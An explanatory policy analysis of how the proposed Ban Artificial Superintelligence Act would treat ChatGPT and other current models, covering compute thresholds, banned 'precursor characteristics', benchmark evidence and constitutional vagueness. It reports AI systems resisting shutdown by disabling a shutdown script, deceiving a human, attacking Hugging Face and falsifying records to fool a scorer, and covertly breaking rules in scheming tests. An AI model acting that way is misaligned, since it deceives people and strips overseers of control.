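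Training compute can also be estimated from the number of chips and how long they ran. Meta reported that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations for that training. Meta also reported 30.8 million hours of chip time, on chips that can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. Chips usually reach only part of their maximum speed in training, and at 40% the total is 4.4 × 10^25. The two estimates differ by about 16%, but both are well above the line.

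The formula should count only the parameters that a model uses for each token, which in some models are only part of the total. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting 37 billion parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24, about a third of the threshold. Counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly suggest that the model was covered.

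Many companies no longer publish these figures, so outsiders have to estimate them. A regulator with the power to inspect company records could get much more accurate figures.

### How many models are above the line

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models from 12 developers, with about two announced each month during 2024. Even if that pace did not increase, the total would have passed 60 by December 2026.

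Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, including 45 to 148 above 10^26.

Many companies can now afford training at this scale. If chips run at 40% of their maximum speed and cost $3 per hour each, 10^25 operations cost about $21 million. The leading companies spend far more. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 50 times the bill's threshold, to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The pause would therefore also stop companies well behind the leaders.

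### Thresholds in other laws

The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold for a much milder purpose. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. S. 2938 also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

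| Law or bill | Training compute | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10^25 or more | Pause, then a charter and federal approval |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Publication and incident reports |
| S. 2938 | More than 10^26 | Compulsory participation in federal testing |

Sanders and Casar combine the lowest threshold in the table with the harshest consequence, a pause. A low threshold makes some sense for a pause, because companies could keep training quite powerful models just below a higher one. But it also affects many more companies, and stopping their work costs them far more than requiring a report would.

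The other lawmakers also planned for their thresholds to become outdated. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold. Under SB 53, a state agency must recommend updates each year. Congress Docket reports that S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced system, which would take effect if Congress approved it. The press accounts of the Sanders–Casar bill mention no such procedure.

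### What a compute threshold misses

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^25 operations to train in December 2026 would take only 1.25 × 10^24 two years later. During a pause, a company could then lawfully build a model as capable as one the pause had originally prevented.

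A more capable model can take less compute to train. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, although GPT-5 was better at most tasks.

Part of the reason is that companies have put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The simple formula doesn't capture this stage well, because generating the attempts takes extra computing. Reinforcement learning can account for a large share of the total. When xAI presented Grok 4, it showed about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for the initial training. SB 53 expressly counts reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning. If the Sanders–Casar bill counted only the initial training run, a company could do half the computing without it counting toward the limit.

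Training thresholds don't count the computing a model uses to answer questions, but increasing that computing can also make the model more capable. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on visual puzzles. The model solved 76% with a limited amount of computing and 88% with 172 times as much. Its training compute was the same in both cases.

Specialized models can be worrying at a much smaller scale. EvolutionaryScale used about 10^24 operations to train ESM3, a protein-design model. Biden's executive order on AI addressed this with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, one-thousandth of its general threshold. The accounts of the Sanders–Casar bill mention only one threshold.

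In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues from problems like these that such thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend them in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter to find models that need a closer look. They do so mainly because a developer can calculate training compute before training starts, whereas nobody can be sure of a model's abilities until it exists. The bill's approval process would use compute roughly as Heim and Koessler recommend, but its pause would stop every project above the threshold without a closer look.

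### The precursor characteristics

The provision on precursor characteristics could cover some of the systems that a compute threshold misses. According to Reason, the bill lists six of these characteristics. Press accounts name four:

- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity of a system to modify its own functions
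- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

The first three come from Roll Call and the fourth from Reason. The other two may be "subverting shutdown commands" and "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks", the dangerous capabilities that Sanders and Casar mentioned in their September summary. This is a guess, but it seems unlikely that the sponsors would drop two of their main examples.

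The wording is broad. "Uplift" ordinarily means making somebody more likely to succeed, which even a chemistry textbook does, so a regulator would have to decide how much help counts. "Modify its own functions" could mean changing the model's weights or only rewriting the software tools it uses. Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, notes that self-improvement is a matter of degree, and that even automated hyperparameter search, in which a program chooses the settings for a training run, is a weak form of it. Developers have used such searches for many years.

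### Whether these systems are banned or only monitored

The press accounts seem to differ on what happens to a system with one of these characteristics. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a "ban" on such systems. Stan writes that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a "warning sign", which sounds more like monitoring.

The evidence favors reading the provision as a ban on these systems. Casar is one of the bill's two authors, and Reason, which quotes the provision directly, also reports that the bill would outlaw them. The press release that Gizmodo quoted also described the announced bill as a ban on systems with dangerous abilities.

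Stan's description is compatible with this, because a precursor is a sign of something to come, and the department would have to watch for these characteristics to enforce a ban on them. According to the September summary, the agency is responsible for monitoring frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle".

Under the ban, a developer would break the law by building or keeping a system with a precursor characteristic. If the introduced bill keeps the summary's provision for removing dangerous abilities, the developer could make the system lawful by removing the characteristic, without having to destroy the system.

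Reason's account suggests that the ban has no compute threshold, so it could apply to quite small models. The ban would also continue after the pause, when the department could approve an advanced system only if it had none of the six characteristics.

### Whether current models have these characteristics

The evidence on weapons is mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. These precautions don't show that the models would give novices that help.

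Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested this more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks relevant to virology. Some could use AI models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences could also be due to chance. The models were from mid-2025 and much weaker than those of late 2026, so the result is little evidence of how much help a novice could get now. The study also didn't measure how much AI helps experts, who could do more with good advice.

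Current models can deceive humans. In a safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment and persuaded a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Wijk and colleagues found that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to falsify records of what they had done. The falsification was aimed mainly at an automated scorer, so a developer could argue that it was not an attempt to deceive humans. But the characteristic is the capacity to deceive, and a model that can write a convincing lie has that capacity even if it rarely lies.

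Whether a system meets the self-modification criterion depends on how broadly a regulator reads "functions". In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite its own software while the underlying model stayed the same. The share of programming problems it solved rose from 20% to 50%. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues had a model write its own training material from passages of text, which the researchers' software then used to update the model's weights. When the model answered questions about the passages without seeing them, its score rose from 33.5% to 47%. The bill might ban this model even though it would not count as advanced, since its developer used less than a tenth of 10^25 operations to train it.

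AI is also speeding up AI research. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it called the model "instrumental in creating itself", because its staff had used early versions to find errors in the training process and analyze test results. This probably counts as accelerating AI development, but whether it does so "greatly" depends on a threshold that does not appear in any of the press accounts.

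If the remaining two characteristics are cyberattacks and subverting shutdown, there is evidence for both. The attack on Hugging Face was an unauthorized cyberattack. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told models to solve a series of simple problems and warned them that a script might shut the computer down before they finished. Some models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled the script to continue. The instructions strongly affected how often they did this.

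Removing the characteristics would be much easier in some cases than in others. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues showed in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that a developer can leave dangerous biology out of the training data with little effect on a model's other abilities, and that the missing knowledge is then hard to restore by fine-tuning.

Deception is a harder problem, because the ability to mislead people draws on the same skills as writing fiction or understanding a negotiation. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained o3 to follow rules against covert behavior. Across a range of tests, the share of cases in which it secretly broke rules or withheld information fell from 13% to 0.4%. The training reduced deceptive behavior but did not remove the capacity to deceive, and the bill would prohibit that capacity.

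## Whether ChatGPT and other current models would be covered

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is not law, so it covers no model today. If Congress passed the introduced version unchanged, it would probably cover the models behind ChatGPT through its pause on advanced systems and its ban on precursor characteristics. Those models would probably also count as artificial superintelligence under the announced wording. Under the introduced wording, whether they count depends mostly on which humans a regulator compares them with.

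### Which models run ChatGPT

ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI has changed the model behind it many times. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 on a version of GPT-3.5. As of December 2026, the strongest model OpenAI offers the public is GPT-6.2 Astra. Its main rivals are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4.

ChatGPT can also run on several models at once. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, free users who reached their usage limit got a smaller version until the limit reset. If only the larger model met the bill's definition, some people using ChatGPT could be using an illegal system while others used a lawful one.

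The bill applies to "systems", so a regulator would probably judge each model together with the tools that ChatGPT gives it, such as web search. If the regulator found that one of these systems was ASI, OpenAI could still keep the ChatGPT website and name and run the service with a weaker model, as long as that model was lawful.

### What the sponsors and their critics have said

Neither Sen. Bernie Sanders nor Casar appears to have said whether the bill would cover ChatGPT. Casar came closest in a 3 September press release from Sanders's office, where he contrasted the first ChatGPT with newer models that he thinks nobody can properly control. However, neither test depends on whether people can control a system.

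Casar also said the bill would not pause all AI systems, Roll Call reported. This is correct, because the pause applies only above a compute threshold. But OpenAI's best models are almost certainly above that threshold, so his statement is no reassurance to people who use them.

Sanders has described superintelligence in a way that would exclude current models. In a post that Axios quoted, he called it "an artificial mind smarter than any human", which implies a comparison with the best human. But the published definitions just use the word "human", and courts usually give a sponsor's remarks much less weight than a law's text.

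OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios. If he meant AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, he came close to conceding that the model meets the first test. His remark would be useful to a prosecutor, but it is weak evidence of what the model can do, because company presidents tend to praise their products on release day.

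Outside commentators disagree about current models. Ganglani wrote in October that "No AI today actually meets the bill's definition". He maintains a collection of benchmark results and saw nothing in it close to general superhuman performance. He added that the best language model still fails tasks a competent intern can handle. Such failures are weak evidence, because a system that beats humans in most domains would be ASI even if it failed an intern's tasks in the others.

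Del Schlangen concluded in Reason in November that the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier laboratories are developing today. He relied on a statement in the sponsors' press release for the introduced bill that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are among the bill's six precursor characteristics, and the September summary had suggested that hacking would be one of them.

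Ganglani and Schlangen could both be right. Ganglani's claim is about the definition of ASI, whereas Schlangen's is about the separate ban on precursors.

### Evidence that current models pass the first test

The case is clearest in mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding the shortest set of links that connects all the points in a network. It makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", while they verified, simplified and clarified the result. The Riemann hypothesis, which had been perhaps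 the most famous open problem in mathematics, was also proved with AI that month.

A model that solves a problem that generations of specialists failed to solve has outperformed the best humans on that problem. This doesn't show that it is better than them at mathematics overall, because researchers publish a model's successes and rarely its failures. But it would be hard to argue that GPT-6.2 Astra is worse at mathematics than the median professional mathematician.

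*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides a more systematic comparison between models and human experts, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. The standard for each task was the best attempt from a group of 24 human experts, which is much more demanding than the median. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as those best attempts.

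The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, they would have matched the experts' best attempts only three or four months before reaching Opus 5.5's result, so a regulator who tested models once a year could easily miss the change. However, the experiment measured only how efficiently the models chose experiments, which is one part of a researcher's job. The result would also matter less if "performance" in the bill means only the quality of the finished work.

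In medicine, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested a system built on OpenAI's o3 in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), using difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. At its best, it was right in 85.5% of cases, while a group of experienced physicians averaged 20%. The comparison overstates the AI's advantage because the physicians could not consult colleagues, books or search engines, which they would normally do for a difficult patient.

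The first test requires a system to do well in many fields. One of the broadest comparisons of AI models with professionals is *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI. They had professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors, write tasks based on their own work. The professionals averaged 14 years of experience, so they were probably better than the median in their fields. A task took an expert about seven hours on average. Other members of the same occupation then compared a model's work with the expert's without knowing which was which.

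The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and 83% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Models available in December 2026 are considerably stronger.

GPT-5.2's results show how much the sponsors' change of wording could matter. The judges preferred its work to the experts' in 49.8% of comparisons and called another 21.1% ties. If every task counts equally, GPT-5.2 would comfortably satisfy "match or exceed" but narrowly miss "exceeds" in "most" tasks. Newer models probably satisfy both wordings.

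GDPval's main weakness as evidence is that its tasks are unusually tidy. The model receives the relevant files and clear instructions, and makes one attempt. Professionals often have to find out what a client wants, argue with colleagues and notice that the instructions were wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues also chose occupations in which most of the work is digital, though this matters less for a definition limited to cognition.

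General benchmarks confirm that the newest models are well ahead of those in the early GDPval studies. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, ranked third behind those two on a separate index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

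Epoch AI set its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best current models are further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 was above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But no score on the scale represents human performance, so a regulator could not use the scale to decide whether a model exceeds it.

### Evidence that they fall short

A month after GDPval had put the best model close to parity with experts, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) found that the best AI agent succeeded on only 2.5% of freelance projects. It tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

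That result is more than a year old, and current agents almost certainly do better. The contrast between the two tests still matters because they covered different kinds of work. A regulator that tested mostly document and spreadsheet tasks might have found that a model matched humans at most of them, while one that tested mostly design, sound and video tasks would have found that it failed at nearly all of them.

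OpenAI's report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

A competent researcher would presumably finish most of these tasks, so the agents were less reliable than the people they worked for, though they may have been much faster when they succeeded. The overall success rate is also hard to interpret because staff decide what to delegate. They probably keep tasks they expect an agent to fail, which makes the agents look better than they are. As the agents improve, staff are likely to give them harder work, and the success rate then understates the improvement.

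Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But AI wrote most of the company's production code. The 88% figure is good evidence that the models cannot replace a software team, but it doesn't show that they are worse than the median programmer. Junior programmers also need steering, and that doesn't mean they perform below human level.

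Models have done poorly at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better proposal from each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

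With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The test also treats the experts' opinion as the correct answer, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose points for disagreeing with them. Still, the models' poor scores make it hard to claim that they exceed humans across AI research as a whole, even though Opus 5.5 did well at choosing experiments.

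They also make mistakes on everyday questions. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on voting logistics before the November 2026 elections, as NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The error rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit got similar results on the website.

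The testers did not ask people the same questions. A county election clerk would surely make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT, but the median adult, answering from memory, might well make more.

### How the strongest public models fare

If the comparison is with the median adult, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 would pass the first test under either wording, because they have far more knowledge of nearly every specialized field than most people do.

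If the standard is the best human in each field, ChatGPT and other current models would not meet either wording of the definition. They may have reached that level in parts of mathematics, but there is no comparable evidence for most other professions.

The result is less certain if the models are compared with the median professional, which is probably the most sensible choice. GDPval suggests that they at least match professionals across a broad range of written work, so they probably count as ASI under the announced wording. The introduced wording requires them to exceed professionals in most domains, and whether they do depends on what a domain includes. For example, they may already be better than the median lawyer at drafting memos and contracts, but nobody has tested them well enough on other parts of the job, such as calming a frightened client or managing a case for two years.

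A regulator would have a weaker case for covering current models if it counted mental abilities instead of fields of work, because GPT-5 was weak at memory when Hendrycks and colleagues tested it, and newer models may be too.

The second test is less likely to cover these models, because nothing they have done publicly comes close to disempowering humanity. The announced clause about "undermining" the US government leaves some doubt, since a capable hacking agent might be able to undermine it.

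Current models are much more likely to be covered by the ban on precursor characteristics. Their capacity to deceive humans is probably enough, and the characteristic that Reason emphasizes, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, may apply as well. Schlangen thinks it clearly does, because no adverb limits the word "automate". But the bill refers to automating the "process" of research and development, which could mean all of it. OpenAI's 46% success rate and Google DeepMind's dependence on human steering suggest that current models can't yet automate the whole process.

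"Greatly accelerate" is easier to satisfy. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, as Reason noted. Most people would say that doubling the pace greatly accelerates it. But Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its own progress in October. How much a model accelerates research seems to depend partly on the company using it, although a characteristic is supposed to belong to a system.

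### Older, smaller and stronger systems

The original ChatGPT of 2022 would almost certainly not be ASI. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT in the lowest of their five levels a year later, and its model, GPT-3.5, was below the compute threshold. But it might have a precursor characteristic. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with either a person or a program. About half of those who talked to GPT-3.5 took it for a human, as did 22% of those who talked to ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules. If deceiving some humans for five minutes is enough, the bill would ban even ELIZA. A regulator would have to set a minimum, and GPT-3.5 could be above or below it.

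Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index in early December. Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, which makes little difference to the announced first test but makes "exceeds" harder to satisfy. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a 2025 model with 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. That took about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the threshold. K3.1 Pro is much stronger, but its training compute is uncertain and could be above or below the threshold.

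Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%. The bill would require a developer to remove the capacity altogether, and a model that scores 81% very probably still has it.

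A narrow scientific model such as AlphaFold meets neither test and is far below the compute threshold. The bill would most plausibly cover a model of this kind through the characteristic about weapons. Predicting the shape of an existing protein gives little direct help to someone designing a biological weapon, but a model that designs new proteins might help more.

Teams of agents can do work that no single agent could finish in a reasonable time. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of the company's agents, under one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. If a team counts as one system, it is at least as likely to meet the first test as the model it runs on, unless the regulator compares it with a team of people. Agents that work together are also more likely to meet the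 second test than a single agent, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July fell far short of it.

The strongest candidates for ASI are models that the public cannot use. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. A startup used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a longstanding open problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run.

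If the best public models are close to the threshold in the bill as introduced, a far more powerful private model has probably crossed it, and keeping it private would not make it lawful. Outsiders cannot check, because the companies have published little about their private models.

### What coverage would mean for a model already in use

The effect on ChatGPT would depend on which part of the bill applied. If GPT-6.2 Astra counted only as an advanced system, people could probably keep using it during the pause, but OpenAI could not train its successor. Users might notice nothing at first, but the model's knowledge would gradually go out of date, although web search would partly make up for this.

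If the model behind ChatGPT had a precursor characteristic, Reason reports that no person could "develop, possess, fund, or deploy" it, even inside a company. OpenAI would therefore have to remove the characteristic or stop using the model, including for its own research. OpenAI probably couldn't remove the capacity to deceive without ruining the model, so in practice it would have to withdraw the model. Replacing it with an older model might also be unlawful if the older one could deceive people.

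If the model counted as ASI, OpenAI would have to destroy it and would not have the option of repairing it.

OpenAI's staff could not go to prison for having trained the model before the bill became law, because the Constitution forbids criminal punishment for acts that were legal at the time. But that protection would not cover keeping or running the model afterwards. None of the press accounts mentions an exemption or a grace period for existing models. Without one, a company could be in violation on the day the law took effect, unless it had already shut its model down.

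Ordinary ChatGPT users would face little legal risk, because they send their questions to OpenAI's computers and never possess the model. A court that read "fund" very literally might apply it to a monthly subscription, but the word more naturally refers to investors. Anyone who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, however, would possess a copy, as would an American company that hosted it for customers. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is in China, largely beyond the reach of American prosecutors, so in practice the ban would fall mainly on the model's American users.

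Ganglani reassures developers who build apps on AI models that they are not the bill's target, which is probably what the sponsors intend. But a company that puts a banned model into its own product could be said to deploy it. Even if the company isn't covered, its product would stop working if OpenAI withdrew the model.

Because of these consequences, Congress is unlikely to pass the precursor ban unchanged. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, and Sanders and Casar have not told them that they might lose its current models. The sponsors could avoid banning these models by exempting those released before a certain date, or by defining each characteristic in terms of a measured level of danger.

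### Verdicts by system

The table applies the bill to six kinds of system, comparing each with the median professional. "Likely" means the system probably meets the test or falls into the category.

| System | First test, announced wording | First test, introduced wording | Second test | Compute threshold (10^25) | Precursor characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current frontier model (GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4) | Likely: matches professionals at a broad range of written work | Unclear: may not exceed them in most whole fields | Unlikely, unless "undermining" the US government is enough | Likely: GPT-4 passed it in 2023 | Likely: can deceive people, and may greatly accelerate AI research |
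| Older chatbot model (GPT-3.5) | Unlikely: below professionals in most fields | Unlikely: same reason | Unlikely: very limited ability to act alone | Unlikely: predates the first model above it | Unclear: can fool some people briefly |
| Open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Likely: only months behind the frontier | Unclear: a weaker case than for frontier models | Unlikely, with the same doubt about "undermining" | Unclear: Kimi K2 was below it | Likely: strong hacking skills remain |
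| Narrow scientific model (AlphaFold) | Unlikely: covers one field | Unlikely: same reason | Unlikely: cannot plan | Unlikely: far too small | Unlikely, though a protein-design model might help with weapons |
| Large team of frontier agents | Likely, if the team counts as one system | Unclear: the fair comparison may be a human team | Unlikely on present evidence, but more plausible than for one agent | Likely: each agent runs on a model above it | Likely: agents have carried out an unauthorized cyberattack |
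| Unreleased stronger model | Likely: stronger than models that probably pass | Likely, if it is as powerful as Axios reported | Unclear: little public evidence | Likely: comes from a leading developer | Likely: at least the same abilities as public models |

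## Who would decide, and whether the definition is too vague to enforce

If the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act became law, officials at the new Department of Artificial Intelligence, federal prosecutors, judges and juries would have to apply its definition, and they could reach different conclusions about the same model.

The department would enforce the prohibition with advice from an AI Advisory Board of experts, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The board might recommend comparing models with the median professional, but nothing in the press accounts indicates that the department would have to follow that recommendation. Because the department would be part of the Cabinet, the president could dismiss its head over an interpretation he disliked.

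The Department of Justice would bring criminal charges. A judge would decide what the definition means, and a jury would have to find beyond reasonable doubt that the system met it. Regulators usually need much less proof, so the department could order a company to destroy a model and a jury could later acquit the people who built it. Judges would probably also decide whether to impose the "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve. Ganglani writes that a court could order this.

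The department would write rules for AI development, but none of the press accounts mentions a power to refine the definition of superintelligence. That power would matter because the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term. If the bill does, the department could publish a list of domains and a percentile for each, and courts would mostly check that it had stayed within its authority. Without that authorization, the list would be little more than advice, especially in a criminal trial. The Court noted in *United States v. Apel* (2014) that it had never held that the government's reading of a criminal law deserves deference.

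A power to refine the definition would also be risky. One administration could set the threshold so high that the ban never applied, and the next could lower it to cover a company it disliked.

### What a developer would have to know

The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which Reason counts among the bill's main problems. An engineer who is sure that a new model will exceed humans in most domains, and trains it anyway, acts knowingly. An engineer who thinks there is a 30% chance that it will may be acting recklessly, while one who never suspected it has probably committed no crime, even if the model turns out to be ASI.

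This could discourage companies from investigating closely, because an internal memo that put the chance at 30% would be strong evidence for prosecutors. But avoiding the question altogether would also be risky, since courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

Courts usually require a defendant to have known the facts that made an act criminal, but not to have known that it was illegal. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that Harold Staples knew his rifle could fire automatically, but not that he knew the law required him to register it. Under the bill, the same rule would protect a developer whose model was unexpectedly capable. It would probably not protect one who knew all the test results but thought that "human" meant the best human alive, because that is a mistake about the law.

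### Getting an answer in advance

After the pause, a company could get a partial answer from the department's review of its development plans. If the department accepted a plan, it would presumably have concluded that the proposed system was not ASI. Courts generally refuse to convict people who reasonably relied on an official's assurance that their conduct was legal. But the assurance would cover only the system in the plan, and the finished model might be more capable than predicted.

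None of the press accounts mentions a procedure for asking whether a particular system is ASI. Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids companies to bribe foreign officials, a company can describe a planned deal to the Justice Department, which must reply within 30 days. A favorable reply creates a presumption that the deal is lawful. Sanders and Casar could adopt a similar procedure, although 30 days is a short time to test a frontier model.

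### The vagueness objection

Commentators on the bill have made parts of the argument that its definition is too vague. Ganglani writes that it would jail researchers for "building something nobody can yet define", and sympathizes with the company lawyer who has to tell engineers what they may train. Gary Marcus's fear that authoritarians would manipulate the rules is a complaint about arbitrary enforcement. The legal doctrine is much older than the bill and comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

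1. A criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and must guide officials well enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement. The Supreme Court stated this rule in *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983).
2. Courts tolerate less vagueness in criminal laws than in civil ones, and this law carries up to 20 years in prison.
3. The first test does not specify which humans to compare a system with, which domains to count or how to measure performance.
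4. The choices matter, because the same model can be ASI when compared with the median adult and lawful when compared with the best specialist.
5. A developer therefore cannot tell whether training a model is a crime, and a prosecutor can choose whichever reading produces a conviction.

The first two premises are settled law. The third is true of the sponsors' summary and of press paraphrases of the definition, and the fourth follows from the third. The conclusion is the weakest step, because most criminal laws are unclear in some cases and courts still enforce them. Two recent Supreme Court decisions show how much uncertainty makes a law too vague to enforce.

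In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a law that greatly increased the sentences of people caught with a gun after three violent felonies. The law counted as violent any crime that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The government said this included Samuel Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barreled shotgun. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that two uncertainties together made the clause unconstitutional. Judges had to estimate the risk by imagining an ordinary version of the crime, and they had no standard for how much risk was enough. The Court also rejected the argument that a vague law is valid as long as some conduct clearly falls within it.

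In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court struck down a similar clause, 5–4, for the same two reasons. The government had used the clause to try to deport James Dimaya, a permanent resident from the Philippines with two burglary convictions. Deportation is a civil matter, but four of the five justices in the majority applied the strict standard for criminal laws because the consequences of deportation are so severe. The fifth, Justice Gorsuch, saw no reason to single out deportation and thought other civil laws could deserve equally strict review.

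The bill's first test has a version of both problems. It provides no way to measure performance and little guidance on how much is enough. The words "exceeds" and "most" help with the second problem, but "a broad range" hardly does. Under *Johnson*, the government could not save the test just by describing a hypothetical machine that outperforms everybody at everything.

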